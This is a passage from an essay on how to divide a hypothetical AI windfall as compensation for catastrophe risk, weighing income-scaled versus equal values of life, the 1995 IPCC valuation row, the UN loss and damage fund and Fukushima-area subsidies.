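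Jones also allows for age. He values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million and that of someone with 30 years left at $7.5 million, or $250,000 a year in both cases. At that rate, a 1% risk would be a loss of $150,000 for the 20-year-old with 60 years left and $22,500 for the 80-year-old with nine. The ratio is the same as for years lost because the calculation values every year equally.

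But $10 million is an American figure, and poor people can't pay as much for safety. Suppose the value of a life rises in proportion to a country's output per person:

| Yearly output per person | Value of a statistical life | Price of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| $85,000 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| $8,500 | $1 million | $10,000 |
| $850 | $100,000 | $1,000 |

If the girl lived in the middle country and was three times as likely to die as an American man, her risk would still be valued at less than a third of his.

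The amount people would pay to avoid a risk is also an odd guide to compensation, because the girl can't offer money she doesn't have. It would be more natural to ask how much she would demand before agreeing to the risk, which her income doesn't limit. She might still accept less than the banker, since $10,000 would change her life much more than his. But she might agree to a low price only because she urgently needed the money.

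### The row over the 1995 climate report

Economists working on the IPCC's second major report scaled the value of a life to income, and several governments objected. They valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer developing ones, Fred Pearce reported in *Global row over value of human life* (1995). The economists included David Pearce of University College London and, according to Down To Earth, R. K. Pachauri of India's Tata Energy Research Institute.

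India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory" in a letter to other ministers. In July 1995, at a meeting in Geneva, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and elsewhere vetoed a summary of the work. They wanted one value for everyone, preferably the higher one.

The value placed on a life could affect whether cutting emissions looked worthwhile. The Independent reported that most of the deaths would be in developing countries, mainly from strokes and heart attacks caused by heat. The economists estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would do damage worth 1.5% to 2% of the world economy. Aubrey Meyer, of the campaign group the Global Commons Institute, said that preventing the doubling would cost more than 2%, so governments would conclude it was cheaper to do little. He also noticed that, when valuing future lives, the economists assumed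 that poor countries would stay poor, while other IPCC work assumed that they would grow richer.

David Pearce refused to revise the chapter and called the dispute "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He accepted that a common value might be legitimate but said the IPCC hadn't asked for one. He also said averaging the values would have little effect on the conclusions, and that there was no scientific basis for giving everyone the highest value. He denied that the chapter justified inaction.

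A revised summary won approval in Montreal that October. It included reservations about the differing values, according to Hansard (1995), the record of the British parliament. Times Higher Education reported that the summary now said its authors would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally. This seems to contradict Pearce, but that may depend on which equal value they used.

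Suppose a sixth of the world's people live in rich countries, and nine in ten climate deaths occur in poor ones. Ten deaths would then cost:

- $2.4 million with separate values of $1.5 million and $100,000
- $3.3 million if every life had the world average value of about $333,000
- $15 million if every life had the value of $1.5 million

With these invented proportions, averaging raises the cost of the deaths by about 40%, while using the rich countries' value multiplies it by more than six.

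### The case for one value

By 2001 the IPCC favoured a common value. Its report that year said that many analysts found different values unacceptable for a policy that the whole world had to agree on, and gave an estimated world average of about 1 million euros. The IPCC acknowledged that this was not what individuals would pay. Its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) described the recommendation as a way "to treat all human beings as equal".

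There is also an economic argument for a common value. A dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If it matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, the girl's $10,000 for a 1% risk is as large a sacrifice as the American's $100,000. Their losses are then equal, and the dollar amounts differ only because their incomes do. The IPCC said that adjusting values in this way was broadly consistent with how governments redistribute income.

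Scaled values do make sense for some decisions, such as how a poor country spends its own limited money. If it spent $10 million to save one life on its roads, it might have no money left for vaccines that would save hundreds. But scaled values are a poor basis for compensation when an AI company imposes a risk on other people, because they make it cheapest to endanger the poorest.

### Deaths, years or money

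If the girl and the banker each face a 1% risk, there are four ways to measure what they stand to lose. The table uses a value of $10 million for the banker's life and $1 million for the girl's in the third row, and $1 million for both in the fourth:

| Measure | Girl, 10 | Banker, 50 | What counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of death | 1% | 1% | Each life |
| Years lost | 0.65 years | 0.35 years | Each year of life |
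| Money, scaled to income | $10,000 | $100,000 | Each dollar |
| Money, one value for all | $10,000 | $10,000 | Each life |

Putting the same money value on every death therefore ranks people exactly as their chance of death does. It is harder to choose between counting deaths and counting years of life lost. Someone who thinks that killing an 80-year-old is as bad as killing a child should count deaths, while someone who would save the child first because she has more life ahead of her has a reason to count years.

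Counting years can also build existing inequality in life expectancy into the measure of loss. A ten-year-old in Zurich might have 75 years left, compared with the girl's 65, so the same risk would count as a bigger loss for the Swiss child. Health statisticians sometimes avoid this by using one life expectancy for everyone of the same age. The two children would then lose the same amount, and the banker would still lose less than either.

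## What unequal exposure would do to people's shares

Suppose AI companies agree to give away a windfall worth $1,000 for every person alive, about $8 trillion in total. Ten percent of people have good protection and a vulnerability of 0.1 in survivable catastrophes. Another 60% have a vulnerability of 0.8. The remaining 30%, such as poor families in crowded cities with weak governments, have a vulnerability of 1.7. These numbers are illustrative, and the vulnerabilities average 1 across the population.

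Based on the AI experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament, everyone faces a 3% risk of dying in an extinction event. Catastrophes that humanity survives add another 2.25 percentage points to the average person's risk, if they kill 25% of people on average.

### Who would get what

For someone in the most exposed 30%, the chance of death is 3 + (2.25 × 1.7), or 6.825%. The average person's is 5.25%. The most exposed people therefore run 1.3 times the average risk, and their exposure-proportional share is $1,300. The same calculation gives these results for everyone:

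| Group | Vulnerability | Chance of death | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest 10% | 0.1 | 3.225% | $614 |
| Middle 60% | 0.8 | 4.8% | $914 |
| Most exposed 30% | 1.7 | 6.825% | $1,300 |

The most exposed people are 17 times as vulnerable as the safest but get only about twice as much money, because extinction risk is the same for everyone. With other assumptions about the risk, the shares change a lot:

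| Assumption | Safest 10% | Middle 60% | Most exposed 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction risk | $100 | $800 | $1,700 |
| Best-scoring superforecasters | $252 | $834 | $1,582 |
| All superforecasters | $518 | $893 | $1,375 |
| AI experts | $614 | $914 | $1,300 |
| Only extinction risk | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| AI experts, with risk priced by income | $5,111 | $761 | $108 |

The last row multiplies each person's risk by 10 in the safest group, 1 in the middle group and 0.1 in the most exposed group. Multipliers like these could arise if safer people were also richer and officials used a value of a statistical life that rose with income. The most exposed people would then get $108 each, while the safest, who face less than half as much risk, would get $5,111. These multipliers change the shares far more than any disagreement between forecasters does, and they reverse the order of the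 groups.

In this example, 70% of people would get less from proportional shares than from an equal division. If everyone voted for whichever gave them more, equal shares would win easily. The same would happen wherever a minority was much more exposed than everyone else, so it could be hard to win a vote for proportional shares even with a fair case for them.

### Three ways to divide it

The simplest rule is to pay everyone $1,000. A compromise between this and paying in proportion to exposure is to give everyone the same base amount, plus a supplement for the most exposed. For example, if everyone got $900, the remaining $100 per person would fund a supplement of about $333 for each person in the most exposed 30%.

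| Rule | Safest 10% | Middle 60% | Most exposed 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Floor and supplement | $900 | $900 | $1,233 |
| Proportional shares | $614 | $914 | $1,300 |

The supplement gives the most exposed people more than three quarters of what they would gain from proportional shares, and it requires much less information. Officials would have to identify the most exposed people, but they wouldn't have to work out whether a banker's bunker would protect him or whether his vulnerability was 0.1 or 0.8.

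Its main flaw is that it pays the safest people too much. Under Broome's rule, stronger claims require more, so someone with a vulnerability of 0.8 should get more than someone with 0.1, but both get $900. The safest people get $286 more than their proportional share, and most of that money would otherwise go to the most exposed.

How much this matters depends on the size of the windfall. For someone living on $2 a day, the $300 difference between an equal share and a proportional one is five months' income. But Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy in which 5% of output would give everybody $40,000 a year. Proportional shares of that would range from about $24,600 to $52,000, and even the lowest is more than twice world output per person in 2017.

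Bostrom and colleagues argue that when a state is that rich, giving something matters most, and whether it gives 0.1% or 10% may matter much less. The choice among the three rules also seems to matter much less, because with a windfall that large nobody would be poor under any of them. A person who had run twice her neighbour's risk could still reasonably complain that getting the same payment was unfair.

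### When nobody knows who is more exposed

Uncertainty about who is more exposed makes proportional shares more equal, because a person's exposure is their chance of death given the available evidence. If researchers could not tell who was more exposed, everyone's expected vulnerability would be 1, and each person's proportional share would be $1,000.

Researchers do know something, though. Suppose officials sort everyone into the three groups, but only half of each group is sorted correctly and the other half is picked at random from everyone. Someone placed in the most exposed group would then have an expected vulnerability of 1.35, halfway between 1.7 and 1. The shares would be about $807, $957 and $1,150. Even sorting this badly would leave half the difference from an equal share.

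Doubt about which hazard will strike also moves some people's expected shares closer to equal. The girl is more vulnerable to a pandemic and the banker to a long blackout, so their expected vulnerabilities could both be close to 1. But a poor family in Cairo might have a vulnerability of 1.5 in either, so not knowing which will strike is no reason to give them only an equal share.

People can also be unsure how large a gap is while being fairly sure which way it runs. Murray and colleagues' estimates for a pandemic like that of 1918 implied a sixfold gap between developing and rich countries, and Ferguson's objection could reduce it to twofold. Suppose that people's vulnerability in every survivable catastrophe followed one pattern or the other:

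| Gap in vulnerability | Share in developing countries | Share in rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | $1,086 | $657 |
| Twofold | $1,048 | $810 |

Developing countries get more either way. An equal division would be right only if other catastrophes cancelled out the difference, for example by killing mostly people in rich countries who depended on electricity. Some of the evidence on harvests suggests this could happen. But it would be a strange coincidence if the effects cancelled out exactly, and anyone who favours equal shares because of uncertainty should be willing to change them as evidence comes in.

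Bostrom and colleagues make a different argument from uncertainty, based on the gains from AI. Nobody is sure who will build advanced AI or where, and an extra dollar is worth less to people the richer they are, so most people would benefit from an insurance-like arrangement that shared the proceeds. This is a good reason to share the windfall widely, but it doesn't settle whether to pay exposed people more, because insurance normally pays people only after they have lost something.

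### Paying the victims afterwards

Perhaps the scheme should cover survivable catastrophes only after they happen, when it would be clear who had lost and people would be left to pay and receive compensation. Compensation for extinction risk has to come beforehand, because nobody would be left afterwards, and it should be equal because the risk is equal. On this argument, officials would never have to estimate who was more exposed.

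In the example, extinction makes up 57% of the average person's risk. The scheme could therefore give everyone $571 now and keep $429 per person in reserve. If a catastrophe then killed 25% of people, the reserve would provide about $1,714 for each person who died, payable to their family. The average payment per person in each group, counting the $571, would be as follows:

| Group | Death rate | Average from the reserve | Average in total |
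|---|---|---|---|
| Safest 10% | 2.5% | $43 | $614 |
| Middle 60% | 20% | $343 | $914 |
| Most exposed 30% | 42.5% | $729 | $1,300 |

These totals equal the proportional shares, but nobody has had to measure vulnerability in advance. If the catastrophe were a blackout that killed mostly city dwellers, their families would automatically get most of the money. If no catastrophe happened, officials could eventually divide the reserve equally.

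But the 2.25 points of survivable risk are all risk of death, so the $1,714 would go to the wrong people. Those who died in a pandemic couldn't collect it, though their surviving children might. Under the Risk Compensation Principle, people in cases like this should be paid beforehand. Later payment therefore works much better for lost homes and wages than for lost lives.

The reserve also might not survive the catastrophe. If it consisted of shares in AI companies, a war over data centres could make them worthless just as millions of families made claims. And a government that held the money might put its own citizens first.

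Climate policy is a recent test of whether rich countries pay for disasters afterwards. At a 2022 United Nations conference, developing countries won agreement for a fund to help them with loss and damage from climate change. In August 2026, a flood that followed a collapse of ice and rock killed more than 1,400 people in Nepal and left over 5,000 missing. AFP's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million for Nepal* (2026) reports that the fund's board held its first emergency meeting in October and set aside $20 million. That is the most a country can request in one application, but it is less than 0.5% of the $4.78 billion that Nepal's government estimates rebuilding will cost. Nepal still had to submit a proposal before it could get the money.

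The fund had paid nothing to any country by November, according to AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026). Rich countries had pledged $822 million, while developing countries had requested $2.8 billion. One of the fund's two chairs told AFP that it was not an emergency response fund.

A shortage of money was only part of the reason for the delay. Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million* puts contributions to the fund, as opposed to pledges, at about $630 million. The board was still deciding what the fund was for and how countries should apply. An AI reserve could avoid some of this delay if its founders settled the rules and put in the money before any catastrophe. An unfunded promise by AI companies to pay victims later would probably do worse than the climate fund, because an AI catastrophe might bankrupt the companies.

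Someone with doubts about the reserve doesn't have to choose proportional shares. The scheme could pay everyone in advance for all the risk to their lives and keep a smaller reserve for lost homes and livelihoods. But the advance payment would then cover survivable catastrophes too, and officials would again have to decide who was more exposed to them.

### Arguing over who is vulnerable

Measuring people's exposure would cost money, and everyone would have a reason to dispute the result. In the example, changing from equal to proportional shares moves 9% of the money from one group to another. If measurement cost more than that, officials would spend more on deciding who gets the money than the decision would move. Proportional shares would leave the less exposed people worse off even if measurement were free. The most exposed people would still prefer them until the cost reached about 23%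 of the windfall, which would reduce their $1,300 to the $1,000 they would get from an equal split.

The climate fund's members have already had this kind of argument. UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage and guidance to the Fund* (2026) sets out the fund's founding rules, which require the board to consider the best available data on countries' exposure and sensitivity to climate change. The rules state that such data may be limited for some countries. They also require a minimum share for the least developed countries and small island developing states, and safeguards against giving too much to any one country or region.

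The rules left the minimum to the board, which set it at a meeting in Barbados in April 2025. Bomzan (2025), in *Loss and Damage Fund Board establishes modalities for start-up phase*, reports that developed countries wanted a firm minimum of 50%. Developing countries proposed only aiming for 50%, perhaps because many of them belong to neither group and would be competing for the rest. Some board members from developed countries reportedly wanted a minimum as high as 80%. The board settled on 50%, which it could later review.

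The loss and damage fund's negotiation over how to divide $250 million was bad-tempered. The meeting ran more than two hours over time, and the Barbados Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *FRLD Global Workplan Rules Named BIM* describes the division of money between countries and regions as "a highly divisive issue". The Barbadian board member told colleagues she was prepared to lock them in the room until they decided, according to Devex's *Inside the loss and damage fund's first year and what comes next*. Governments would probably argue even harder over $8 trillion.

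Whether 50% is generous depends on whether one counts countries or people. The two groups make up 49% of the countries that can apply, according to Climate Analytics' *Loss and damage fund gearing up to deliver early support* (2025), so the minimum gives them almost exactly an equal share per country. But in 2025 they had only roughly 1.2 billion of the nearly 7 billion people in developing countries, so even the minimum would give them between four and five times as much per person as other developing countries. An AI scheme that divided money by country would have the same ambiguity. Equal shares for India and Vanuatu would give each Vanuatuan thousands of times as much as each Indian.

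The minimum works somewhat like a supplement for the most exposed. The United Nations already had lists of both groups, so officials didn't have to calculate a score for every country, and no government could get onto a list just by lobbying well at the Barbados meeting. But the lists are crude. The small island states include Singapore, which is richer per person than any of the fund's largest donors, and neither list includes Pakistan, where floods in 2022 killed more than 1,700 people and affected about 33 million.

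### Okuma's archery hall

Japan has much longer experience of paying communities beside a hazard. In 1974 its parliament passed three laws that subsidised local governments for accepting power plants, especially nuclear ones. *Hooked on Nuclear Power* (Onitsuka, 2012) describes their effect on Okuma, one of the two towns that shared the Fukushima Daiichi plant. By 1978 the plant provided 88.5% of the town's tax revenue. In 1979 Okuma's budget was 26.6 times as large as in 1965.

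The payments were meant to get plants built, not to compensate each resident for a measured risk. Still, they show what can happen when money depends on distance from a hazard. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the plant, and everyone in Okuma had to leave. The town had been in danger, so the money had gone to at least some of the people at risk.

Wind and rain also carried heavy fallout elsewhere. The village of Iitate, with 6,544 people, lay in the main radioactive plume. Its residents had to stay away until 2017, according to Asanuma-Brice, Evrard and Chalaux, in *Why did so few refugees return to the Fukushima fallout-impacted region*. The campaigner Kanna Mitsuta (満田, 2025) notes in *原子力災害対策指針改正の経緯と改正案のポイント* that the whole village had to leave even though it was more than 30 kilometres from the plant. The government based some of its later evacuation orders on the radiation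 dose people were likely to receive, because distance alone had not predicted the dose well.

Japan's rules for supporting areas around nuclear plants aren't based on where fallout might land. Under a 2000 law, *原子力発電施設等立地地域の振興に関する特別措置法*, the prime minister can designate these areas for extra help with development. The criteria are that neighbouring places need to develop together, that the plant generates enough electricity, and that the area isn't part of a big city or already industrial.

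Engineers knew where the plant was and could have studied the prevailing winds, but someone dividing an AI windfall doesn't know where a designed pathogen would first appear or whose power grid would fail. An AI scheme that paid people according to where they lived would therefore probably make more mistakes than Japan's payments did, unless it used broad differences that would matter in many kinds of catastrophe, such as whether a country had working hospitals.

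The form of the payment also mattered. Okuma built a sports centre with a swimming pool, a martial arts hall and an archery hall. Residents of neighbouring Futaba then demanded the same, and Futaba built an athletic park. When residents had to evacuate, they lost the use of these facilities, whereas money they had saved from cash payments would have helped them start again elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues list both cash transfers and a global development fund among the ways to share AI's financial proceeds. For compensating people at risk, cash has the advantage that they can still use it if they have to move.

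Onitsuka also describes how the payments made towns depend on the hazard. Futaba's government and the plant's owner were planning two more reactors when the disaster happened. Town leaders had secretly agreed to the original plant, and residents learned of it two years later. If an AI scheme paid governments extra for exposing their people to danger, some might accept too much danger, and their people might again find out only afterward.

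### People who protect themselves

Proportional shares also penalise people who make themselves safer. Suppose a woman in the middle group spends $100 on a respirator and stored food, which halves her vulnerability from 0.8 to 0.4. Her chance of death falls from 4.8% to 3.9%, and her share falls from $914 to $743. Her precautions have cost her $271 in total, made up of the $100 she spent and the $171 drop in her share.

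Reducing her risk would usually still be worth the lost payment. If she values her life at $1 million, in the sense economists use, lowering her chance of death by 0.9 percentage points is worth $9,000 to her. If she is very poor and values her life at $100,000, the reduction is worth only $900, so losing $171 of her payment would deter her more. If the average payment were $40,000, she would lose nearly $6,900 and might decide to stay in danger, although a payment that large would also make her richer and more willing to spend money on safety.

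Officials could avoid the problem by ignoring what people buy. They could set a person's share by country, for instance, and pay her the same whether or not she owned a respirator. The banker would then get his full payment even if he had an excellent bunker. That seems a minor drawback, because so few people have bunkers that reducing their payments would barely change anyone else's share.

A bunker owner might even argue that he should get a larger share. He spent $500,000 because other people's AI projects put him in danger, and that money is a loss, just as the cost of air filters is a loss to a family living beside a polluting factory. In principle he is right, because money spent to avoid a danger is part of the harm it causes.

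Counting such costs, however, would have the absurd result of paying rich people more because they can spend more on safety. The scheme pays $1,000 for an average risk of 5.25 points, or about $190 per point. If everyone's life is worth $1 million, a one-point risk is a loss of $10,000, so people get back about 1.9 cents for each dollar they lose. At that rate, the bunker's owner would get about $9,500, more than nine times the average payment, while someone who bought a $50 respirator would get 95 cents.

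A limit would solve most of this. Officials could count only the cost of cheap protection that works for ordinary people, such as a respirator and a few weeks of food. If profits began to arrive while the danger continued, officials could give people these supplies instead. A respirator would cost $50 of the $333 supplement for each person in the most exposed group, and it might do some of them more good than $50 in cash.

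Governments would face the same perverse incentive as the woman with the respirator. Suppose a country of 50 million people improves its hospitals and power grid, lowering its people's vulnerability from 1.7 to 1.2. On the AI experts' figures, that would prevent about 560,000 expected deaths by 2100. But each person's proportional share would fall from $1,300 to $1,086, which would cost the country about $10.7 billion. A sensible government would improve the hospitals anyway, but one that expected to lose office in two years might consider only the $10.7 billion, or might exaggerate how bad its hospitals were.

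Equal shares avoid this problem. The floor with a supplement makes it worse, because a country that improved just enough to leave the most exposed group would lose $333 per person at once. Officials could set everyone's share from past data and leave it unchanged for ten years, for example, so that building a hospital in that time would not reduce a country's share. The shares would gradually become outdated, but that would be a reasonable tradeoff for better hospitals.

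None of the three rules would give AI companies a reason to make their systems safer. Each rule divides a fixed sum, so the companies would pay the same amount to the same people even if they doubled every risk. A charge for each percentage point of risk would reward them for reducing it. At $190 per person per point, companies that reduced the chance of extinction from 3% to 2% would save about $1.5 trillion. But calculating the charge would require an estimate of that chance, and forecasters disagree widely about it.
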